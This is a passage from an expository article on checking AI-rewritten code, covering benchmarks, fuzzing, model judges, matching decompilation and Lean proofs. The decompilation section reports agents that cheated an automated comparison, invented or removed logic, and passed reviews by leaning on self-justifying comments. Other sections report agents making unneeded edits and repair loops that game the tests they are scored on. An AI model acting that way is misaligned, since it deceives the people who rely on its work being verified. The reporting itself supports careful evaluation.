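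Models can also break code that they haven't seen. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 clean up 450 Java files, showing the models one file at a time. Warnings from a static analyzer fell by 68% to 73%. But some rewrites removed public methods, which other files may call, even though the instructions limited changes to the public interface. One automatic check required a rewrite to keep at least 85% of the original's methods, but a single missing method can break a caller. Waseem and colleagues treat the rewrites as candidates that still need compiling, testing and human review.

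### Repairing rewrites until the tests pass

Many of the failures that Cordeiro and colleagues found look easy to fix, and they built an agent, RefactorAssist, to fix them automatically. StarCoder2, an older open model, produced the initial rewrites, and 68.4% of them compiled and passed their tests. Simple rules then restored deleted imports, closed open brackets and corrected obvious type errors, raising the pass rate to 80.3%. For each remaining failure, GPT-4o generated an explanation of the error and StarCoder2 generated a new rewrite, up to ten times. The pass rate reached 85.1% after one attempt, 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten.

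The best of several setups reached 94.2%. When StarCoder2 received only the error messages and a list of the changes, it repaired 39.7% of the failures that the simple rules had left. Adding GPT-4o's explanation raised this to 70.8%.

However, the loop stops when the tests pass, and the same tests also produce the score. The 94% figure therefore means that the loop can get nearly all rewrites to pass a known set of tests, but the share that kept their behavior could be considerably lower. Repeated attempts may favor hidden errors, because a rewrite with a visible error goes back for repair while one with a hidden error is accepted. In Dristi and Dwyer's data, about a fifth of the faulty rewrites had only hidden errors before any repair began. A fairer measurement would keep some tests out of the loop for the final score. The pass rate also doesn't show whether the repaired code was still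 easier to read than the original.

### What current agents break

FrontierRefactor, the benchmark in which agents try to make code faster, does keep its tests hidden while the agents work, and it covers much newer models. Wang and colleagues ran six of them 180 times each and counted a rewrite as correct only if it matched the original on every check. The pass rate ranged from 57.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 79.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 78.9%.

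The kind of task mattered at least as much as the model. In half the tasks, the agent improved the code in its original language, and in the other half it translated the code into Rust or Go:

| Scale of the task | Median length of the original | Passed, same language | Passed, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 48 lines | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Module | 186 lines | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Package | 1,420 lines | 86.5% | 32.6% |
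| Repository | 14,280 lines | 95.4% | 74.1% |
| All tasks | 420 lines | 86.5% | 57.0% |

A translation has to reproduce everything the old language did automatically, such as how it converts types or rounds numbers. Packages are especially hard to translate because outside code can call any of their public functions, so the contract covers many details. A whole repository's contract is narrower because it covers only what the finished program's users can observe. The 74.1% figure is also less certain than the others because only three of the repository tasks were translations.

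Within the same language, agents did better on whole repositories than on the shortest pieces of code, probably because they could leave most of a large program alone. Only 17.8% of the attempts in the original language produced a verified speedup, so some agents may have preserved the behavior by changing little of importance.

Many of the failed attempts were nearly correct. In a package that handles network addresses, an agent replaced Python code with bit shifts. The new code was faster and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, but it broke some obscure rules about subnet masks, which mark the part of an address that identifies its network. The benchmark counts this as a failure, which is reasonable for a refactoring because any caller that relies on those rules would get wrong answers.

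These results are only indirect evidence about rewriting for readability. Making code faster often means replacing its algorithm, whereas much readability work is renaming, commenting and splitting up functions, so the same agents would probably break less than 13.5% of programs in a routine cleanup. But making a dense bit trick readable also means replacing its algorithm with a plainer one, so the figure may be about right for the most opaque code. The translation results matter less, because people rarely translate a program into Rust just to make it easier to read.

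The most direct evidence comes from *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026), in which GPT-5.1 rewrote 230 Java snippets for readability five times in a row. The paper reports that broken functionality was "rare but non-zero with each iteration". The model made substantial changes in early rounds, such as renaming variables and splitting up methods, and changed less and less in later rounds. When the prompt focused on names, it sometimes renamed the same things back and forth.

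A small risk of introducing a bug adds up over repeated rounds of refactoring. If each round breaks a program with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break in *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* were 2%, five rounds would give a 9.6% chance. Since most of the restructuring happens early, it makes sense to stop after a round or two. Peitek and colleagues also recommend an explicit stopping rule.

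### When a repair breaks correct code

A workflow that automatically looks for bugs in rewrites and fixes them will often run on rewrites that have no bugs. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied this case in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, to find and fix bugs in 800 short C++ programs from programming contests, some correct and some not. Each model then repeated the task on its own output. It saw only the current code, without the problem statement or any earlier version.

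They measured the damage rate β, the chance that a correct program becomes incorrect in one round, and the repair rate α, the chance that an incorrect one becomes correct. For runs that started from a correct program, with the models' random variation turned off, the rates were:

| Model | How it edits | Damage rate β | Repair rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One change at a time | 29.3% | 6.2% |
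| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Rewrites the whole program | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One change at a time | 42.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewrites the whole program | 9.9% | 1.6% |

If these rates stayed constant, the share of correct programs, *s*, would settle where the losses in each round (*s*β) equal the gains ((1 − *s*)α). That gives *s* = α/(α + β), or about 17% for Gemini making one change at a time. This is a rough estimate, because many runs stop early and the rates vary with the starting point. When Gemini started from incorrect programs and rewrote them whole, it was slightly more likely to fix an incorrect program than to break a correct one (10.1% against 7.3%).

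Some runs never reached a stable version of the code. In one, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and changed it back in the next round. It justified the first change by saying that the length should be `l - k + 1`, which the code already had.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracks whether the model classifies code as buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which kept it from breaking any of the correct programs but also from repairing any of the incorrect ones.

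Current models that are told what the program is for do much better. Farrag gave six models from 2026 a written requirement along with each short program, and asked for a verdict, an explanation and, if needed, a fix. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. They also proposed 406 fixes for programs labeled correct, and 17.5% of these failed the tests or didn't run. Some programs labeled correct turned out to have real defects, and excluding them raises the failure rate to 28.9% (35 of 121). But the models rejected only 5.9% of the programs that were really correct. Multiplying the two rates suggests that applying every fix would have broken about 1.7% of correct programs.

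On larger projects, agents often edit code that needs no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, and they made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. In a similar experiment with other models, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found such edits in 60% to 90% of runs. An unnecessary edit isn't always harmful, but somebody has to review it. Telling agents to leave correct code alone reduced these edits but also made them leave more real bugs unfixed.

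Requiring evidence of a fault before allowing a repair seems to work better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested this on formal specifications, which are requirements written in logic. When a model diagnosed the problems itself, the repairs broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, and broke more specifications than they fixed. When a deterministic program made the diagnosis, the repairs broke only 1.3% of the correct ones. In refactoring, the original code can supply similar evidence, because any input for which the two versions give different outputs shows the model what to repair.

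## Checking that rewritten code behaves the same

One input that gives different results in two versions of a program proves that they aren't equivalent. Proving that no such input exists is harder, and no single procedure can do it for every pair of programs. To see why, suppose somebody had written a function `same(p, q)` that always finishes and always answers correctly whether `p` and `q` are equivalent. Anyone could then write this:

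```python
def a(x):
    return 0

def b(x):
    if same(a, b):
        return 1
    return 0
```

If `same(a, b)` returns True, then `b` returns 1 while `a` returns 0, so the two functions differ. If it returns False, then `b` always returns 0, just as `a` does, so they are equivalent. Either answer is wrong, so `same` can't exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop.

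This rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every program. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is still useful, because a team can keep the old code in those cases. Few real programs are built to defeat their checker, as `b` is, and a rewrite usually closely resembles the original.

Some functions have few enough inputs to test them all. A function that takes one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a fast compiled program can get through in seconds or minutes. Testing every 64-bit integer would take more than 580 years at a billion values a second. For most code, a checker has to either test some of the inputs or analyze many of them at once.

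### Existing tests

Running a project's own tests is the easiest check, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, tests missed about a fifth of the faulty rewrites.

Passing tests can be even weaker evidence if they never run the rewritten code. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found many developers' tests don't adequately exercise the methods and fields that a refactoring changes. Before starting a rewrite, it is therefore worth measuring which lines the tests run.

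The missing tests are often short, but it is hard to know what they should check. Gheyi and colleagues collected 41 bugs in which a Java editor's automated refactoring produced code that compiled but behaved differently. For each bug, they supplied one test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one, and these tests average 15 lines. In one bug in the IntelliJ IDEA editor, a refactoring moved `x[0]` outside a condition that had protected it, so the program crashed when `x` was empty. Even experienced IntelliJ developers couldn't understand the change from the first bug report.

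### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing uses the original program's output as the expected result, so nobody has to work out the expected results separately. A tester provides the two versions and an input generator, and a pass means the versions agreed on every input generated.

How much that is worth depends on how rare the disagreements are. If a share *d* of the possible inputs exposes a difference, *n* independent random inputs find it with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The faulty power-of-two rewrite, which counts the 1s in `bin(x)`, goes wrong only on −1, −2, −4, −8 and so on:

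| Range of the random inputs | Values that expose the bug | Inputs tried | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 10 of 2,001 | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| All 32-bit integers | 32 of 4,294,967,296 | 2,000 | 0.0015% (1 in 67,000) |

The second tester does twice the work but almost certainly misses the bug. A 99% chance of finding it in the full range would take about 618 million random inputs. If *n* random inputs reveal no difference, a tester can be about 95% confident that *d*, the fraction of inputs on which the two versions differ, is below 3/*n*. For 2,000 inputs that limit is 0.15%, so more than six million of the 32-bit integers could still give different results.

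Choosing better inputs helps far more than adding more of them. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, so a standard set of boundary values for an integer is 0, 1, −1, the largest value and the smallest. Two of these, −1 and the smallest value, −2,147,483,648, expose the bug. Another method is to pick the length of the number first (from 1 to 31 binary digits), then a random number of that length, then a random sign. On average, one input in 31 is then the negative of a power of two, so about 140 inputs give a 99% chance of finding the bug.

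Coverage guidance helps when a bug sits behind a condition that random inputs rarely satisfy. The fuzzer records which parts of the program run on each input, keeps any input that reaches new code, and makes small changes to it to produce new inputs. Suppose a program reads a file only if its first four bytes are correct, and checks them one at a time. A random file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. A guided fuzzer can find the first byte after about 256 tries, keep it, and move on to the second, so in the ideal case it needs about a thousand tries to find all four. A fuzzer that tracked coverage would also show whether any input had reached the error branch in which Schneier's `break` became a `continue`.

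Coverage guidance wouldn't help much with the power-of-two bug, though. Testing 8 and 6 already makes the rewrite return both of its possible answers, and −8 runs no new code. Boundary values and coverage guidance find different bugs, so it makes sense to use both.

Fuzzing also misses any behavior that the comparison leaves out. If the comparison covers only return values, a rewrite that no longer writes to a log file can still pass. A very strict comparison reports differences that no caller depends on, such as returning 0 instead of False. Somebody has to decide which behavior the rewrite must preserve before the results are of much use.

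### Models as judges

A model can be used to compare both versions and look for inputs that no generator would produce. Gheyi and colleagues tested this on 226 real refactoring bugs from three Java editors. In 41 of them the refactoring changed the code's behavior, and in the other 185 the result didn't compile. They gave each model the code before and after refactoring and asked whether the new version compiled and behaved the same. A model that reported a change in behavior also had to write a test, and its answer counted as correct only if that test compiled with both versions and passed on exactly one.

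| Model | All 226 bugs | 185 compile errors | 41 behavior changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.5% | 77.8% | 92.7% |

The last column matters most, because a compiler finds compile errors reliably and with little effort. One NetBeans refactoring produced the expression `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`, which fails to compile because a plain Java integer has no methods. GPT-5.4 accepted it in all five runs, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B rejected it every time.

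Models have improved at this task. In an earlier study of 70 faulty refactorings in Java and Python, Gheyi and colleagues found that the best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, detected 84.3% of them. The comparison is rough because the two sets of bugs differ.

There are several reasons not to rely on the newer scores. The programs averaged only 11 lines. The bug reports were public, some since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. When Gheyi and colleagues turned off the random variation in GPT-5.4's answers, its score on behavior changes fell from 92.7% to 58.5%, and it declared 15 of the 41 faulty refactorings safe.

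A judge must also accept correct refactorings. On 50 of them, GPT-OSS-20B raised seven false alarms and GPT-5.4 raised two. Both of GPT-5.4's false alarms came from tests that used reflection, a Java feature that lets a program inspect its own internals, to detect a change that ordinary callers couldn't see. This is another case of the contract problem, and a more precise prompt might have prevented it.

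If 260 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty, as in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, a judge that catches 92.7% of them and wrongly rejects 4% of the correct ones would accept about 710 correct rewrites and 19 faulty ones. About 2.6% of the accepted code would then be faulty. If the judge caught only 58.5% of the faulty rewrites, that share would be about 13%. The true figures could easily be worse, since models' mistakes in longer programs may be harder to find than old editor bugs in short ones.

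A model is much more useful as a judge of rewritten code when it is asked for a test that shows any change in behavior. Anyone can run the test to check a claim that the behavior changed, but a verdict of "equivalent" comes with nothing to run. It makes sense to ask several times and keep any test that reveals a difference. GPT-OSS-20B found 38 of the 41 changes on its first attempt, and by its third it had found every one at least once. Judging all 226 cases with GPT-5.4 cost about 79 cents.

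Models do worse on other benchmarks, such as CETBench, which Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. CETBench applies random sequences of transformations to pairs of programs, so that some of the resulting pairs are equivalent and some aren't. Even simple transformations made the models much less accurate, and comparing programs in two different languages was harder still. Further training on such pairs helped.

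Gheyi and colleagues also altered their programs, but they added only inert material, such as comments, unused variables and unused classes. GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed (93.8% before and 94.2% after). Ignoring an unused variable is probably easier than following a program whose working parts have changed.

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used harder pairs of programs, including machine code from a superoptimizer. In the hardest categories, the best models of early 2025 scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Current models are very likely better, but opaque code like this is where a reviewer would most want a second opinion.

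### Reapplying a model's idea with a tested tool

Another approach is to discard the model's code and have a conventional refactoring engine redo the model's changes on the original code. Liu and colleagues did this with RefactoringMirror, the tool described earlier.

Suppose a model cleans up the function that totals payments. It renames the parameter `a` to `payments`, stores the condition `t[1] > 0` in a named variable, and accidentally changes `>` to `>=`. The tool can recognize the first two changes as "rename parameter" and "extract variable". The third change is not a refactoring, so the engine never makes it.

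This division of labor suits the strengths of the model and the refactoring engine. Experienced developers rated 63.6% of GPT-4's refactorings as equal to or better than those of human experts, but a model can make mistakes while copying out code, whereas an engine follows fixed rules. The engine doesn't help the model decide what to refactor. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only to improve a file, it found 28 of 180 places (15.6%) where human developers had refactored. It found 86.7% once the prompt explained the kind of change to look for and narrowed the search.

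A result from RefactoringMirror is only as reliable as the refactoring engine behind it. Liu and colleagues give IntelliJ IDEA as an example of a well-tested engine, but it accounts for 64 of the 226 bugs that Gheyi and colleagues collected. Those bugs come from eight years of reports about a widely used product, so the risk in any one refactoring is probably small, but the tool should still run the compiler and the tests afterwards. RefactoringMirror also keeps the names the model chose, including any misleading ones.

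### Source code that compiles to the same bytes

People who reconstruct old video games use a much stricter check. They have a game's machine code but not its source code, and they try to write readable source code for it. In matching decompilation, they accept a piece of C only if the original compiler, with the original settings, compiles it to exactly the same bytes as in the game. If the whole program matches, the machine runs the same instructions as before, so the program behaves the same on every input, including its speed and bugs, and there is no need to test a sample of inputs.

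The method does require the right compiler. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis describes working on the racing game *Snowboard Kids 2*. Lewis inferred from patterns in the instructions that its developers had probably used a particular old version of the GCC compiler, then tried different versions and settings. With the names shortened, one of the functions that Lewis recovered looks like this:

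```c
void func_B0858(short *arg0) {
    if (*arg0 < 4)
        func_57564(4);
    else
        func_57564(*arg0);
}
```

Rewritten code can compile to the same bytes as the original and still have misleading names or comments, even though readers depend heavily on both. Suppose a function in a game passes a number to another function, but never a number below 4. The bytes don't show why. A programmer could rename the function `set_lap_count` or `set_volume`, or add a comment claiming that 4 is the number of players, and the compiler would produce the same instructions each time. Choosing good names and comments requires studying how the rest of the game uses the function.

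Matching doesn't guarantee readable structure either. C code can include machine instructions directly, so a "decompilation" could match perfectly even if it were just the original instructions in a C wrapper. Lewis also warns about a tool that makes random changes to the code and keeps whatever improves the match. It is good at fixing the last small differences, but when used early it can produce code that no developer would have written.

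### What AI did to matching decompilation

When a check gives an exact pass or fail, AI agents can keep trying for hours without a person grading each attempt. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* identifies this as a major reason for the sudden progress in 2026, along with better tools and years of earlier work by volunteers.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a chart of progress on Lewis's project. The share of matched code rose from 20% to 25% between September 3 and November 17, 2025, then to 45% by December 2, about twenty times as fast. Lewis had switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and let it run unattended. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes the steps. The agent tries to match one function, saves the result if the whole game still builds, and otherwise adds the function to a list of difficult ones and stops.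 It should give up after about ten attempts without progress. The agent took the simplest functions first, so some of the speedup came from doing the easy work early. But in a short experiment, Opus also matched five of seven functions that had been too difficult for the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

A larger project shows what happens without such a check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild the source code of a popular shooting game. Tom's Hardware identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. The agents got through about 80% of the game, and it started, displayed its menu and loaded maps.

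Heumann then found that the code was "extremely readable" but "semantically wrong". The agents had used wrong types, invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. Readable code and a program that seems to run are therefore not enough to show that a rewrite is correct.

The reviewing agent hadn't prevented this, partly because nobody had given it an exact definition of correctness. It also accepted changes without comparing the code with the original when the agent that made them had written a comment justifying them. Gheyi and colleagues removed all comments from their programs before testing models as judges, so their scores don't measure this weakness. Anyone who uses a model to check a rewrite should probably remove the comments first too.

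Heumann automatically compared the agents' code with the original game. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat the comparison, but the project eventually recovered 99% of the game's functions, including 83% that match byte for byte. The other 16% may also behave correctly, but without an exact match this isn't guaranteed. Heumann estimates that the work used 600 to 700 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). It cost about €1,200 with subscriptions and would have cost more than $200,000 without them.

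On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website where volunteers followed the progress of decompilation projects, announced that it was shutting down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It*, reports the reasons given by its administrator, known as Encounter. Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several people years, but newcomers were now copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI, without helping the people who had started them. Others were rushing out barely working versions of games, and it had become impossible to tell which projects were led by people. Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, reports that the site removed its public list and stopped taking new projects, though existing ones kept their own pages.

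Encounter doesn't dispute that AI speeds up decompilation, with guidance and code review. One complaint is that the percentage of matched code, once a way to keep volunteers motivated, had become a "hollow numbers game". That makes sense, because the percentage measures only what the compiler can check, so a project can reach 100% while every function still has a placeholder name like `func_B0858`.

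Byte comparison also has a modest use in ordinary refactoring. Renaming local variables, adding comments and changing the layout of C code normally leave the compiled program unchanged, unless it contains debugging information or line numbers. Compiling both versions and comparing the files is therefore a quick and very strong check that a model changed nothing else. Most other refactorings change the instructions even when they preserve the behavior, so a mismatch doesn't show that the behavior changed.

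### Proving that two versions agree

A formal proof can show that two versions of the code behave the same on every input, even when their instructions differ. For small functions, a program called a solver can often do this automatically through symbolic checking. The solver treats `x` as a row of unknown bits rather than a particular number, turns both versions into logical formulas, and searches for an `x` that makes their answers differ.

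For the faulty power-of-two rewrite, the solver would quickly return a counterexample such as −8. If the contract allows only positive integers, the tester adds the condition `x > 0`. The solver would then find no counterexample, which proves that the two versions agree on all 2,147,483,647 positive 32-bit integers.

The proof is reliable only if the solver models the language accurately. Python integers have no fixed size, and the original function returns False for −2,147,483,648. But if a tester sets the solver to treat `x` as a 32-bit machine word, subtracting 1 from that lowest possible value wraps around to the highest one. The two numbers have no 1 bits in common, so in this model the bit trick accepts −2,147,483,648, as the faulty rewrite does. The solver would therefore find the other 31 inputs where the two versions differ but miss this one.

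Loops are harder to check because the solver can't work through every iteration of a loop that may run any number of times. One option is to check only a fixed number of iterations, but this proves nothing about inputs that need more. A better option is to find a relationship between the two versions that holds before the loop starts and that each iteration preserves.

For the two functions that add up payments, the relationship to prove is that both hold the same totals. The totals are equal at the start, when both are empty. In each round, both versions add the same ordinary amounts, so the totals stay equal, and by induction they are equal at the end. But the two versions treat NaN differently, as described earlier, so the proof fails at the step for each round. That failure shows what to fix, which fuzzing with only ordinary numbers would not have revealed.

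Translation validation applies this kind of reasoning to every result of a tool that changes code. Researchers developed it for compilers because checking each compiled program against its source is much easier than proving the compiler correct for every program. It also suits language models well. Nobody can prove that a model always preserves behavior, but a checker can prove that a particular rewrite is equivalent to the original, find an input for which the two behave differently, or reach no conclusion. In the last case, the team falls back on weaker checks or keeps the original.

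A proof of equivalence also helps a team that runs the fast version and keeps a readable version next to it as documentation. If the team repeats the proof after every change, the readable version can't become outdated without the team noticing, as ordinary documentation can.

The best-known system built like this is seL4, a small operating system core that controls what all other programs may do. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe first writing a prototype in Haskell, a high-level language that is relatively easy to reason about. They translated it automatically into the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. Then they rewrote the system by hand in C for speed and proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. This guarantee is slightly weaker than equivalence, because a specification may leave some choices open.

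The prototype and the 8,700 lines of C together took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on general tools and research. It is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second system of this kind to take only about six person-years. These figures are for human labor in 2009. Models that can write proofs should reduce them a lot, because the proof assistant rejects invalid steps whether a person or a model wrote them.

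The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler worked correctly. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed most of that assumption by checking the compiled program against the C code. The check covered every function in the original proof at the compiler's first optimization level, and most of them at the second. The proof still did not cover the hardware or the parts written in assembly.

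Few projects could justify 20 person-years of work, but few would need that much, because opaque code written for speed is often confined to a few small functions. Even a complete proof shows only that the two versions agree, so it can't reveal a requirement that both miss, such as the buffer size of 0 in the earlier example, but a reviewer who reads `x > 0` in the reference version has a good chance of noticing it.

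## Shortening a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof is also code, and models now write some that nobody can follow. In the proof assistant Lean, a theorem consists of a statement, the symbol `:=`, and a proof. A small program called the proof kernel checks every step. These two theorems have the same statement, which is that if P and Q are both true, then P is true:

```lean
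theorem long_way (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P := by
  have unused : 1 = 1 := rfl
  have swapped : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
  exact swapped.2

theorem short_way (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P := h.1
```

Here `h` is the assumption that P and Q both hold, `h.1` is its first half, and `h.2` is its second. The first proof includes a fact it never uses (1 = 1), builds the pair "Q and P", and takes the second half of that pair. The second proof takes the first half of `h`, and the kernel accepts both proofs.

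A theorem's contract is just its statement. Other theorems can depend on the statement being true but not on how it was proved, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Anyone can therefore replace everything after `:=`, and the theorem still holds if the kernel accepts the new proof and the statement, the definitions behind it and the permitted axioms stay the same. A bad rewrite fails to compile or takes longer to check, but it can't silently introduce a wrong result, as the power-of-two rewrite did for −8, so nobody has to fuzz the two versions or prove them equivalent.

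This depends on the kernel being correct, so people who want more certainty check the proof with several kernels written by different programmers. It also depends on the statement meaning what its author intended. No kernel can check that, so a person has to read the statement.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

Because Lean can check any rewrite automatically, researchers can train a model to simplify proofs without human examples. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) did this with a small model of 7 billion parameters. It was meant to shorten proofs written by models that learn to prove theorems by trial and error. Those models are rewarded only for correct proofs, and their proofs are often full of redundant steps. For example, the model Seed-Prover wrote a 4,357-line Lean proof for one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 16 times as long as the ordinary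 written proof.

Training began with 145,000 proofs written by another model. In each round, ProofOptimizer tried to shorten every proof four times, and Lean rejected the invalid attempts. If the shortest valid version was at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair became a training example. The next round started from the shortened proofs. A second version of the model was trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the fraction of the proof it removed, or zero if the new proof was invalid or longer.

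To shorten a new proof, the system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one, and repeats the process on that version. Eight rounds shortened proofs in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, by an average of 87%. The average reduction was 57% on PutnamBench, which uses harder problems from a university competition, and 49% on four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs.

These averages give every proof equal weight, but long proofs, which most need simplifying, shrank less than short ones. Total length fell by only 78% on miniF2F, where the mean fell from 334 to 75 tokens, and 45% on PutnamBench, where the mean fell from 1,468 to 811.

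Gu and colleagues also had another model try to repair the failed attempts. Most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after an automatic cleanup, fewer than 5% were shorter than the best version ProofOptimizer had already found.

It is less clear whether the shorter proofs are more readable. The simplicity score counted Lean tokens but ignored comments, so adding explanations didn't improve it, and naming an intermediate result made it worse. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76, which almost certainly helps a reader. But a shorter proof can also be denser, like the original power-of-two function, and the token count doesn't show whether it is. The clearer benefit was speed, since 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast after shortening.

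### A proof with no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, states that every input at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

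Alpöge published the proof as 175,187 Lean files totaling 17,374,215 lines. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), it came with a four-page note instead of a paper because Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

Even the topic of each file was hard to identify. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, uses a classifier to label each one with an area of mathematics. These labels match a language model's classification of the same files only about half the time. The longest chain of imports between files has 203 links.

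People could still check the proof, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files, two tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept an incorrect one.

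One critic, Nielsen, tried to judge the proof by reading it and wrongly concluded that it was empty, because a condition meant to describe some geometry was defined as `True`, so everything satisfies it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, spent 52 hours compiling the files and then traced all 1,478,219 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. Nielsen was right about the condition, but although the proof passes it from step to step, Schiller found no step that extracts information from it.

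The strange condition in the intermediate definition can't make the theorem false. Like the line `1 = 1` in `long_way`, it adds nothing to the proof. A strange definition may be a good reason to doubt a proof written in prose, where it could hide a gap, but Lean's kernel has already checked that every later step follows.

### The lines that people have to read

According to the documentation of the shorter edition, described below, readers need to read one file of statements, the five theorems in the main file, and the list of axioms to trust the result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines in all. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then s has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

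Small changes to this sentence can make it false. It needs the condition about negative even numbers because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition that s is not 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The mathematician David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis left this condition out, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If Mathlib's arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, that statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Mathlib's definition gives about −0.977, so the condition turned out to make no difference.

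Experts had examined Mathlib's statement carefully before the proof existed. The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new with the release, so they need more attention. Still, checking 24 lines and the definitions behind them is much more realistic than checking 17 million lines.

### Why deleting unused code barely helped

About 200 volunteers soon began to tidy the original. The obvious first step was to delete code that the main theorems didn't use. A project called rh-trim found that this could remove at most about 8% of the code, and its reduced version never compiled, according to Jay.

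Even finding the unused parts was difficult. The volunteers' working rule was that they could delete a declaration (a named theorem or definition) if no other file used it. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on the volunteers' tidied version. No other file used 454,574 of its declarations, but 96.5% of these were used within their own file. One of the researchers had deleted eight declarations after a text search found no uses, but the search had missed a name that appeared after a dot, as in `V.thZero`, and the build broke. Three minutes after the deletion, a second change restored six of the eight.

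Their second paper, *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), calculates how much could have been deleted from the tidied version. They followed every dependency from the five main theorems and reached 94.8% of the declarations. Deleting the rest would have removed only 2.8% of the lines that declarations occupy. The volunteers had cut total lines by 16%, but they had also merged files and collapsed thin wrappers.

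The `long_way` proof shows why so little was unused. A cleanup tool can delete the line `1 = 1` because nothing refers to it. The detour through `swapped` is unnecessary, but the tool has to keep it because the last line uses `swapped`, and removing the detour would require a different proof.

### Unfolding the proof and folding it up again

On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, produced with colleagues and Claude. It has a compact edition, written to be as short as possible, and a readable edition with documentation and a guide to the files. According to Jay, Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave direction and advice. Combining the counts by Jay and by Takamatsu and colleagues with those of Molnár (2026), in *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, the sizes are:

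| Version | Files | All lines | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | 17,374,215 | About 15.5 million |
| Readable edition | About 800 | About 477,000 | About 300,000 |
| Compact edition | About 800 | 112,827 | 76,149 |

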